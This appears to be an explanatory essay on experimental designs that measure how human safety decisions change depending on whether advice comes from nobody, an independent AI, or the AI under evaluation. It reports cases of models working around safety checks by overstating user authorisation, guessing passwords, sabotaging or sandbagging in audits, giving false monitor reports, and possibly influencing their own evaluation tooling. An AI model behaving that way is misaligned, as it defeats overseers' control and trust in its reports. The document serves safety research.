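# Experimental designs for testing how advisor type affects human safety decisions

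## Safety decisions, advisors and the basic experiment

A safety decision is a choice to approve or refuse an AI system, or an action the system proposes, on grounds of safety. The person deciding may have only the evidence, such as test results, logs or the command a program is about to run. They may also have a recommendation from an advisor, and that advisor may itself be an AI, possibly the one whose safety is in doubt. Experiments on advisor type compare these arrangements by counting the wrong decisions people make under each. People can err by approving something unsafe or by refusing something safe, and an arrangement that reduces one error may well increase the other.

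### Two decisions

A reviewer may have to decide whether a new model can be released. Developers report pre-release tests in a document called a system card. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model that the company released in February, the decision follows a series of reports. Specialist teams test the model for dangerous capabilities and write up the results, and a separate team criticises the write-up. The chief executive and an officer responsible for the company's safety policy then determine what level of protection the model requires, relying largely on what others tell them.

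The test results don't settle the matter by themselves either. Low enough benchmark scores would have let Anthropic rule out, without further argument, that Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher, but the model had roughly reached the cutoffs. So the company relied on impressions of the model's work and a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that the model could fully do the job with present or near-future tooling, though some thought that powerful enough tooling would change the answer. Two months later, Anthropic conceded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, that its judgments of capability rest increasingly on subjective assessment. The company had also discovered oversights late in the evaluation, which had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. A reviewer who has to rely on such judgments has good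 reason to want advice.

The other decision, whether to let an AI agent take a risky step, is smaller and far more frequent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in steps, using tools to run commands, edit files and visit websites. Before a risky step, it may stop and ask its user for permission. The user sees the proposed command, perhaps with the agent's explanation, and has the patience to consider it for only a few seconds.

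Some of these steps do deserve a refusal. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 at times took risky actions without asking the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that an early version of the model guessed passwords after being accidentally logged out of a service. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, describes cases in which the model worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Such cases made up fewer than one in ten thousand of the outputs that the company monitored. But they matter for the choice of advisor, because a user who asks the agent whether a step is within bounds may be asking the same agent that overstated what the user had authorised.

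### Models in the evaluation of models

For a release decision, the advisors used to be people. This is changing, and the plainest statement of the change concerns Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had made heavy use of the model, through the company's programming agent Claude Code, "to debug its own evaluation infrastructure". They also had the model analyse results and fix problems, all under time pressure. The company named the risk itself: "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities." (A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.)

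Anthropic did not think the risk was significant because it considers models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous and coherent goals of their own, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the search for evidence depended on tools that the model had, in some cases, worked on. For the future, the company worries that hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

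The evaluated system, meaning the AI system being judged, can influence a decision through the evidence as well as through advice. Debugging is not advice, and nobody reports that Opus 4.6 recommended its own release. But an engineer who accepts a model's bug fix without understanding it is trusting the model, and the fix affects the results that the reviewer later sees. An experimenter who wants to study advice therefore needs to hold the evidence fixed.

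The cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 contain no section under a comparable heading, though the practice may have continued. The later cards describe a growing role for other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, describes how the company reviewed the model's behaviour during training. Tools running on the previous model, Opus 4.7, summarised several hundred thousand transcripts and rated the summaries for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again combined expert reading with "extensive model-assisted review".

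Anthropic has also begun asking a model to review the whole assessment. For Opus 5, it gave a different model, Mythos 5, a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and access to many internal discussion channels. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was honest but had two main shortfalls. The draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, although early measurements suggested that it can pass their claims on to users without checking them. The draft also understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic judged the review broadly reasonable and revised the text.

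Here an AI gave advice on a safety matter, and people acted on it. It is harder to say whether the advice improved the assessment, because nobody has a complete list of the draft's faults, and no second group of authors revised the same draft without the review. An experiment can supply both the list of faults and the comparison group.

### Judge, advisor and three conditions

Psychologists have long studied decisions of this form under the name of the judge-advisor paradigm. One person, the judge, receives a recommendation from an advisor but alone makes the decision. In the classic version the judge first gives an estimate, then sees the advisor's estimate, then gives a final one. The researcher computes the weight of advice:

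weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A judge who first says 40, hears an advisor say 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it completely. When the only answers are "approve" and "refuse", judges can't move partway, so researchers count how often judges who at first disagreed with the advisor switch to the advisor's answer.

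Asking for a first answer shows exactly what the advice changed, but a judge who has committed to an answer may defend it. The procedure also differs from ordinary use of an agent, where the user usually sees the request and the agent's explanation together. The alternative is to drop the first answer and compare people who received advice with similar people who did not.

The judge here is a human being throughout. What varies is the advisor, and three conditions matter most.

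With evidence alone, the judge sees the case material but no recommendation from anyone. A model may still have processed the material, as one did for the summaries of training transcripts.

With an independent AI as advisor, the judge sees the same material and also hears from an AI other than the evaluated system. Mythos 5 had this role in the evaluation of Opus 5. The advisor's independence needs to be checked, however. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading on the forum LessWrong, objects that the models which evaluated Opus 4.8 came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Suppose that two systems each misjudge 10 cases in 100. If their errors are independent, they will both misjudge about one of the same cases. If common training leads them into the same mistakes, they may share all ten, and the second system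 will not help the judge catch any of the first system's errors.

A reviewer may also rely on its own earlier reviews, in which case two agreeing reviews provide little more evidence than one. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview review the Opus 4.8 assessment, the model at first found its earlier review of Opus 4.7 and produced a very similar text. It worked from scratch only after an explicit request to avoid such material.

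In the third condition, the evaluated system gives the advice. An agent has a record of what it has done so far and can often explain a puzzling command better than any outsider. But whatever makes the action unsafe, such as a misread instruction or an unintended goal, may also shape the explanation. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between honest mistakes and deception.

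### The skeleton of an experiment

Every experiment on advisor type has the same basic design. The experimenter prepares a set of cases, each with evidence and a correct answer fixed in advance. For example, the participant should refuse a command that deletes the only backup but approve one that deletes a temporary copy. The experimenter randomly assigns each participant to an advisor, records whether the participant approves or refuses, and compares errors across advisors.

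Randomly assigning participants to advisors permits a causal conclusion. If participants chose their own advisor, cautious people might choose the independent AI more often, and their caution would then be mistaken for an effect of the advisor. With random assignment, the groups differ systematically only in the advice they receive, and researchers can use statistics to estimate the likely size of any remaining differences.

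The comparison needs two figures. The unsafe approval rate is the share of unsafe cases that participants approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of safe cases that they approve. Both are needed because an advisor that recommends refusal every time would rank best on the unsafe approval rate alone.

A few terms recur in the description of such studies:

- A control condition is the baseline against which the experimenter measures the effect of the others; here it is usually evidence alone.
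- In a between-participants comparison each person meets only one advisor, and the experimenter compares groups of people.
- In a within-participants comparison each person meets several advisors, and the experimenter compares that person's decisions with one another. Personal differences then cancel out, but habits formed with one advisor may carry over to the next.
- A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. If one advisor appears to cut unsafe approvals by 10 percentage points, an interval from 2 to 18 supports a real reduction, while an interval from −5 to 25 leaves open that there is none.

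An experiment from outside AI safety illustrates the basic design and the importance of the control. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave participants a series of personal finance decisions and randomly assigned them to one of two AI advisors. One advised on every decision, while the other abstained on some, which the researchers picked at random to keep the quality of the advice the same. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Abstention made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the advice they did get, and tended to make others less likely to accept it.

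The control condition in that study was the advisor that always spoke. This was the right baseline for comparing two ways of giving advice, but it cannot show whether either is better than no advice. A study of safety decisions would have the same gap if it omitted the evidence-alone condition.

### Trust, reliance and decision quality

An experiment might measure trust, reliance or decision quality, which are easily confused. Trust is a person's attitude about how dependable the advisor is, and researchers usually measure it by asking. Reliance is behaviour, measured by how far the person's decisions follow the advice, right or wrong. Decision quality is how often the decisions are correct, which researchers can determine only by comparing them with the known answers. People may say they distrust an advisor but follow the advice anyway because checking it is tedious. They may also follow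 the advice faithfully and make worse decisions as a result.

The relation between reliance and quality is simple enough to write down. Let q be the share of cases on which the advisor is right, a the share of right advice that the judge follows, and b the share of wrong advice that the judge follows. With only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice means deciding correctly, so

share of correct decisions = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

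Suppose a judge gets 70 cases in 100 right unaided and follows 90% of all advice, good or bad. With an advisor who is right 80% of the time, this judge would make 74 correct decisions, but with one who is right 60% of the time, only 58. Reliance is 90% in both cases. If the judge instead followed the weaker advisor whenever it was right but only a quarter of the time when it was wrong, reliance would fall to 70% and correct decisions would rise to 90, well above what either achieves alone. The gap between the rate of following correct advice (a) and the rate of following wrong advice (b) therefore matters, and a single figure for reliance doesn't show it.

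Over-reliance means following advice that one should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that one should have followed. Automation bias, the habit of giving automated advice more weight than its reliability and the other evidence warrant, is one cause of over-reliance. In earlier research that Wolczynski and colleagues survey, experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice from an AI, and novices were more susceptible to incorrect advice.

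The experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues could detect only one of the two. Its advice was always appropriate, so self-described experts made worse decisions as they accepted less of it over time. The researchers attribute the decline in acceptance to the accumulating effort of weighing each recommendation against one's own judgment. This finding should worry anyone who plans to attach an advisor to every action an agent takes. But b can't be measured without wrong advice, and b is the most important quantity for a person deciding whether to let an unsafe action through. An experiment on safety decisions therefore has to include cases where the experimenter knows the advisor is wrong.

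## Building cases where the correct decision is known

An experimenter can count a decision as wrong only if they know which decision was right. Researchers who train a model to sabotage its developer's work know that it is a saboteur, but the participant deciding whether to release it cannot be certain of this. To define the correct decision, the experimenter therefore also needs a rule for how much doubt the participant should tolerate, based on how bad it would be to release a saboteur or to withhold a safe model.

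### From a fact to a decision

Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe, given everything the participant has seen. Let C_miss be the cost of approving an unsafe system and C_refuse the cost of refusing a safe one, and suppose for now that right decisions cost nothing. Approval then has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and refusal one of (1 − p) × C_refuse. Approval is cheaper when

p × C_miss < (1 − p) × C_refuse

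which rearranges to

approve only if p < C_refuse / (C_refuse + C_miss)

If approving an unsafe system is as bad as refusing a safe one, a reviewer should refuse when the probability that the system is unsafe is above one half. If approving an unsafe system is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%, so a reviewer who thinks a system is 85% likely to be safe should refuse it.

The rule also covers situations where right decisions earn something. Each cost is then the difference between the payoffs of the right and wrong decisions. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of a traveller deciding whether to book a flight. Booking a punctual flight earns 50 cents and passing it up loses 50 cents, so wrongly refusing costs $1. Booking a delayed flight loses $1 and avoiding it earns 80 cents,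 so wrongly booking costs $1.80. The traveller should book if the chance of a delay is below 1/2.8, or about 36%. In a simpler version of the example, either mistake costs 50 cents and the threshold rises to 50%. The traveller should therefore book a flight with a 40% chance of delay only in the simpler version.

Participants therefore need to know how bad a miss is compared with a needless refusal. Otherwise one participant may treat a miss as twice as bad and another as a hundred times as bad, and they will disagree about many cases without either making a mistake. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers may call people's decisions biased only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best response from the information participants had. They reviewed 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39, the researchers drew conclusions about shortcomings in human decisions,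 but only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants enough information to support such a conclusion.

This standard is strict, and real reviewers rarely have a table of payoffs. A study that doesn't meet it can't show that either group decided badly, but if it assigns advisors at random, it can still show that people with one advisor approve more unsafe cases than people with another.

### Ways to fix the answer

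The most direct way to build such a case is to plant a violation of an explicit rule. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny the actions of a simulated agent. In their illustrative scenario, a user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would break the user's explicit restriction, so the correct decision is to deny the request.

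The correct decision follows from a restriction only if the restriction is clear, and restrictions often aren't. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed data from 113 people who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned task required 11 of these, and 7 went beyond it. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the people the assistant asked, 84% to 100% approved the call, depending on their permission system. For a public post about the user's travels, the range was 21% to 48%.

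Nearly everyone approved the airport call, which doesn't prove that it was wrongly labelled as overreaching, since a good trap also fools nearly everyone. But nothing about the call was hidden, and participants probably thought it was a reasonable thing for an assistant to do, whether or not anyone had asked for it. Yan partly anticipated this problem and separated what the task authorised from what the participant would personally want. People who had to rule on every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones, a figure that falls to 32% if the airport call is excluded. The ranking of the three permission systems stays the same either way, so a doubtful label can distort an error rate without affecting a comparison. It would distort the comparison too if one advisor shared the participants' reading of the task and another shared the experimenter's.

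A planted violation is more informative when it is paired with a harmless case that differs only in the fact that decides the answer. For example, the same command might delete the same file in both cases, but another backup exists in only one. Such a pair distinguishes participants who notice the difference and refuse only the dangerous version from those who are cautious and refuse both. Hossain and colleagues wrote 36 such pairs to test the monitoring software behind their approval screen. However, a participant who sees both versions can find the decisive fact by comparing them. Experimenters can prevent this by splitting each pair across two questionnaires and giving each participant only one. They also need to check that changing one fact has not made the rest of the story implausible.

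Questions with verifiable answers avoid disputes over labels. The participant sees a proposed solution to a science question or a programming task and decides whether to accept it, and an answer key or a set of automatic tests determines whether that decision was correct. However, the decision is no longer about safety. A wrong chemistry answer harms nobody, so participants have no reason to treat accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a correct one unless the experimenter pays them to. Some questions are also too hard for participants to judge. Experts wrote the biology, physics and chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond to be hard for non-specialists even with internet access. A lay participant judging an answer to one of them is mostly choosing whether to trust the advisor.

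When a case has no answer key, experimenters turn to experts to decide the correct answer. In a study of medical advice, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 15 fictional breast-imaging cases. Two radiologists, with 23 and 4 years of experience in breast imaging, reviewed each case together and agreed on the diagnosis and the right next step. Because the patients were fictional, no tissue sample or follow-up could confirm these answers. Experts can share a mistake, and when they confer, the junior one may defer to the senior one. It is safer to have them judge separately and report how far they agree. For a different task, Yan had three people independently label 120 software tools by what each can do. Their agreement on the main labels was 0.88, on a scale where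 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The results give some support to the radiologists' answers. Fourth- and fifth-year residents, who had no part in writing the cases, chose the reference recommendation about 90% of the time, even when the AI's risk estimate supported a different one. Capable readers could evidently reach the answer from the file.

Later outcomes are an unreliable standard for judging whether a decision to use or refuse a system was correct. Harm may take years to appear or never come to light, and an organisation that refuses a system never learns what the system would have done. A reckless decision can also turn out well, so outcomes are a poor guide to whether a person chose sensibly, even when the experimenter knows everything about the system.

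### Models with a known flaw

For release decisions, researchers usually train a model to have a particular flaw and then ask people to find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 of them, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty.

Training a flaw into a model does not guarantee that the model has it. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out the intended behaviour and confirmed that it showed the behaviour more strongly than the original model. Many of their models readily admitted to the behaviour when asked, until further training made them more reticent. Such admissions would ruin an experiment in which the evaluated system is the advisor, because the participant could simply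 ask about the flaw.

How hard the flaw is to find depends on how the model learned it. An automated investigator using its most successful tool identified the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned it from documents about themselves, but the same tool brought only modest gains on models that had learned it from example conversations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites related findings that conclusions from research on models' internal workings varied strongly and unpredictably with the training recipe, and that narrow training left traces that helped investigators identify its purpose. An advisor that catches a deliberately trained flaw may therefore be detecting traces of the training, which a flaw that arose by accident might not have.

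Labelling a model as deceptive can also go beyond the evidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why it is hard to establish that a model is strategically deceptive, meaning that it acts to create a false belief. It may instead be carrying out a learned reflex or playing a role, or the prompt may have changed what it believes. Deliberately training a model to deceive doesn't remove these doubts. In one of their examples, a model that summarised loan applications was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, but nobody knows whether it planned to conceal its bias this way.

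In an experiment on safety decisions, researchers can usually label each case by what the system does and under what conditions, and leave out its motives unless the decision depends on them. If a model's behavior makes it unsafe for a bank to use, the bank should refuse it whether the behavior comes from scheming or a bad habit.

### Anthropic's blind audit

In January 2026 Anthropic tested its own release checks in this way. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five models based on an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had been trained in a way that made them sabotage work done inside Anthropic, and two were benign. The saboteurs were overt, meaning that nobody had trained them to hide their sabotage. The researchers confirmed the difference on tasks held back from training, where all three saboteurs sometimes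 committed unmistakable sabotage and the benign models never did.

An automated auditing agent then tested the models with the settings of a real pre-release audit. It started from about 700 instructions, produced about 2,100 transcripts, and supplied a summary report and average scores for each model. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the benign models, and said he would try hard to block a broad release of any of the saboteurs.

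The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a summary and a set of averages. The benign models also had problems that raised their scores, and one had given a plainly false report when acting as a monitor. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The averages would have exposed all three if the comparison had been with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which behaves better. The choice of benign cases therefore largely determined how well the auditor appeared to perform.

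Catching all three saboteurs is weaker evidence than it seems, because an auditor who caught such models only 37% of the time would still catch three in a row once in twenty attempts. An auditor who wrongly accused benign models more than three quarters of the time would clear both benign models just as often. The five models also share a common ancestor, so they are not a random sample of the models an auditor might face. The only auditor was one of the researchers and among the most practised people in the world at this task, so we can't tell how much of his success any competent reviewer would have matched. He also knew he was looking for saboteurs, unlike a reviewer of an ordinary release.

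The audit also had no condition in which a person worked from the transcripts without the automated auditor's scores and summaries. It tested only the auditor by itself and the auditor together with a person, so it doesn't show what the person would have achieved alone.

Success with overt cases does not carry over to hidden ones either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which investigators had to identify models that were sandbagging, meaning that they performed below their ability on purpose, for example to conceal a dangerous skill. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and gave some of them odd but harmless habits to mislead the investigators. A second team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified one correctly. They suspected all three benign models, and the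 only model they were confident should be deployed was a sandbagger. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

We can't attribute the whole difference to concealment, because the two exercises also differed in the type of flaw, the tools available, and how hard the case builders were trying to win. Still, anyone who had seen only the Anthropic result would have expected a much better score.

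Classifying a model correctly also differs from making the right decision about it. If an auditor gives a benign model a 30% chance of sabotage, he has correctly classified it as probably benign, but under the 9% threshold it should not be deployed. In a real audit, Anthropic would have followed up the warning signs before deciding. The second team wanted to deploy the sandbagging model, although they put the chance that it was sandbagging at 25%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, they should have refused it based on their own estimate.

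Those estimates may not have been sincere, however. To win outright, the team had to give every sandbagger at least 90% and every benign model at most 50%, and Taylor and colleagues think this probably led the team to exaggerate. Experimenters who want to know what participants believe should pay them by a proper scoring rule, under which participants maximize their expected pay by reporting their actual beliefs.

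### What to check before the experiment

A case with a defensible answer is still a bad case if a careful person couldn't reach that answer from the evidence provided, so researchers should check this first. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, four groups judged the same proposals with different amounts of information. One group saw only a short description of the next action, without the user's restriction or the history of the file, and approved 55% of the unsafe proposals. Another group saw the restriction and a full log, and approved 32.5%. Both figures are accurate rates of bad approvals, but only the second measures how well people judge the evidence, because the first group had no way to detect many of the violations.

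Researchers can test whether a case file contains enough information by giving the complete file to a few capable people with unlimited time and no advisor. If they can't agree on the answer, the file is inadequate or the label is wrong. Hullman and colleagues also recommend that, before recruiting participants, researchers simulate an ideal decision-maker with and without the information under study. If the information barely improves the ideal decision-maker's performance, no experiment of realistic size will show that it helps people.

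Irrelevant features of a case should not reveal the correct answer. Unsafe cases tend to be longer because something has to go wrong in them, and their writers may unconsciously make every misbehaving agent polite in the same way. Researchers can check for such clues by removing the decisive fact and asking people, or a simple text classifier, to guess whether each case is unsafe. If half of the cases are unsafe, guesses should be right about half the time, and a score of 65% would mean that something else in the text is revealing the answer. Taylor and colleagues guarded against this by giving one benign model and one sandbagger the same peculiar habits, so that the habits could not be used to tell them apart. Yan varied the order of the actions and kept the overreaching ones from clustering at the end of the day.

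The experimenter then needs to run a pilot to measure how hard the cases are without advice, using people who will not take part in the main experiment. If 98% of pilot participants decide a case correctly, no advisor can improve on that by much. If almost all of them get it wrong, the case may be misleading but fair, or the decision labeled correct may be wrong. The experimenter should interview some of them to find out which.

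A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of how hard a case is. If 70% of people would decide a case correctly, the result from 30 pilot participants can easily fall anywhere between 54% and 86%. Cases chosen because they looked hard in such a pilot will include some that only had an unlucky sample, and these will look easier the next time. An experimenter who compared advised participants with the pilot would credit the advisor with that improvement, so the main experiment needs its own group that sees the evidence without advice. The study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues had no such group. Junior residents chose the right next step in 77% of cases with a correct AI estimate and in 45% with a misleading one. Their unaided accuracy was perhaps somewhere in between, but it was not measured.

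Taylor and colleagues ran a trial round, which tested their procedures for keeping secrets between the teams and showed that simple sandbaggers were fairly easy to handle. The investigators caught one of two, grew moderately suspicious of the other and accused no benign model. The other team then made the final round so much harder that the investigators did worse than guessing. A cautious experimenter would want cases of intermediate difficulty, where better advice can improve decisions and worse advice can harm them.

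The last choice is the share of unsafe cases. Hossain and colleagues gave each person six unsafe and six safe proposals, which uses participants efficiently when the aim is to measure both kinds of error. They point out that real violations are much rarer and that people who almost never see one may start approving by habit. The share also changes the expected loss from a given pair of error rates and can change which decision is correct.

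Suppose a test flags 80% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, and approving an unsafe system is ten times as bad as refusing a safe one. If half of all systems are unsafe, a system that isn't flagged still has an 18% chance of being unsafe, and the reviewer should refuse it. If only one system in twenty is unsafe, that chance falls to 1.2%, and the reviewer should approve it. An experimenter who makes half the systems unsafe but lets participants assume that unsafe systems are rare will count their sensible approvals as errors. So participants need to know what share of systems are unsafe, or to see enough solved examples to learn it.

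### An unsafe system with a clean file

In the second situation, where one system in twenty is unsafe, an unsafe system could pass the test without a warning and have nothing else in its file that stands out. If a participant approves it, and it does serious harm in the story that follows, was the decision wrong?

Approving this system was the right decision by the rule above, even though the system was unsafe. Of every 865 systems with a clean file, about 10 are unsafe. If a needless refusal carries a penalty of 1 and a miss carries a penalty of 10, approving them all gives a total penalty of about 100, while refusing them all gives about 855. A participant who refused this system could only have been lucky. Hullman and colleagues would likewise score a choice against the information the person had. In their example, a person who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has not decided badly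 if the day stays dry.

A standard that excuses every approval of a clean file might also excuse an organisation that tests carelessly, and people affected by an unsafe system care about the harm, not the reviewer's reasoning. This objection is sound, but it concerns whoever decided which tests to run. If the file contains no sign of danger, the remedy is a better file. In the sandbagging exercise, the file was only partly clean, and how clean it looked depended on the tests. The team found nothing suspicious in the transcripts of the model they wanted to deploy. A technique that reads a model's internal activity had pointed to deception, but the team didn't trust it enough to act on it. Training the model on one worked example later revealed what it could really do.

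For every case, experimenters should record both whether the system is actually safe and what a rational person would decide from the file. Approving an unsafe system whose file looks clean then counts as a bad outcome but not a bad decision. Experimenters who want to measure judgment should leave such cases out or report them separately.

Yet these cases are where an advisor with its own information could be most useful. Suppose that, among systems with clean files, an independent AI objects to 60% of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. An objection then raises the chance that the system is unsafe from 1.2% to about 12%, above the 9% threshold. The participant should now refuse a system that they should have approved on the evidence alone. The answer key for a condition with an advisor must therefore account for the advice and its reliability, and participants can meet that standard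 only if they know how reliable the advisor is.

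## Measuring decision errors

Once each case has a correct answer, every decision to approve or refuse has one of four outcomes.

| | Participant refuses | Participant approves |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe case | correct refusal (hit) | miss |
| Safe case | needless refusal (false alarm) | correct approval |

The terms hit, miss and false alarm come from signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can distinguish a signal from noise. Here the signal is danger, so a hit is a refusal when danger is present. The unsafe approval rate is the share of misses in the first row, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of correct approvals in the second.

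Many studies report only accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, which can hide differences in the type of error people make. Suppose two reviewers each judge 50 unsafe and 50 safe cases. One approves 1 unsafe case and refuses 19 safe ones, while the other approves 19 unsafe cases and refuses 1 safe one. Both are 80% accurate, but if approving an unsafe case does ten times as much harm as refusing a safe one, the first reviewer's errors do 29 units of harm and the second's do 191. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Someone who approves everything is right half the time here, but would be right 99% of the time if only one case in a hundred were unsafe.

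### Four ways to ask for approval

Hossain and colleagues report both rates in their study of agent approvals. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, assigned 20 to each of four interfaces and collected 960 decisions.

The conventional prompt gave only a short description of the next action. A second interface added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient, and the full log added the user's instructions and the agent's history in chronological order. The consequence view contained the same facts as the full log but connected them. For example, in the invoice scenario it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the volunteers still had to compare the effect with the user's instructions.

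Volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe actions with the conventional prompt, 43.3% with the exact details, 32.5% with the full log and 24.2% with the consequence view. Most of the reduction therefore came from giving people more information. Approval of legitimate actions also fell, from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 87.5% with the full log and 85.8% with the consequence view.

Only the comparison between the full log and the consequence view isolates the effect of organising the evidence. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence view changed the rate of unsafe approvals by −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8. (A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model.) The consequence view may therefore have prevented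 many unsafe approvals or none. It may also have substantially reduced legitimate approvals, since the interval for that effect runs from −10.9 to 7.5 points. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. When violations depended on a chain of earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each interface.

### Discrimination and caution

Since both kinds of approval fell, the volunteers may have become better at recognising danger, or they may just have refused more often. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer an impression of danger, which is stronger on average for unsafe cases but varies from case to case. The reviewer refuses whenever the impression exceeds some threshold. If the impressions from safe and unsafe cases both follow normal curves with the same spread, two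 numbers describe the reviewer completely:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of unsafe cases refused and F is the share of safe cases refused. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, and a d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell safe from unsafe cases at all. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards approval, and a negative c means they lean towards refusal.

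*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to language models deciding when to act and calls a positive c "conservative". In a safety decision, a reviewer who is conservative in this sense is slow to refuse, which is the opposite of what most people would call cautious. The two reviewers with 80% accuracy both have a d′ of 2.36, but the criterion c is −0.87 for the one who refuses readily and +0.87 for the one who approves readily.

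A change in c alone can lower accuracy and be mistaken for a loss of ability. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of how another AI had supposedly verified them. As the accounts became more elaborate, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but d′ did not fall overall (2.42 without an account and 2.68 with the most elaborate one). The criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58 because the models rejected more correct recommendations. The study did not test people, and the models caught almost every error, which makes d′ hard to estimate precisely. But if people showed the same pattern, they would need advice on when to refuse, rather than the better evidence or training that a low d′ would require.

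Applied to the pooled rates of Hossain and colleagues, who did not report d′ or c themselves, the formulas give the following values.

| Interface | Unsafe approved | Safe approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence view | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

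By these estimates, the richer interfaces improved discrimination and made people more willing to refuse. The evidence is stronger for the change in willingness to refuse. Between the conventional prompt and the consequence view, c fell by 0.57 (95% margin of error about 0.27) and d′ rose by 0.52 (95% margin about 0.54). Both margins treat every decision as independent, but each volunteer made 12 decisions, so the true margins are probably wider.

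Pooling everyone's decisions also usually gives a lower d′ than a typical individual's if people have different thresholds. An experimenter can calculate d′ for each person instead, but z is infinite for a share of 0 or 1, and someone who judges six unsafe cases may well refuse them all. The usual correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), for example, adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of cases. With six cases of each kind, a perfect reviewer has a d′ of 2.93, and a single miss lowers it to 2.26. Individual scores this coarse are of little use, so experimenters need either more cases per person or a statistical model that estimates everyone's d′ together.

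Proposals to use signal detection theory to study human oversight of AI have become common only recently. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that the theory can show whether a feature of the task, the system or the person affects people's ability to detect errors or their readiness to report them. They extend it to unfair outputs, which requires the researcher to choose a standard of fairness first. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that used the theory to study how people check information extracted by an AI. Participants' ability to detect errors was affected by the information they received beforehand and by how the interface presented the material.

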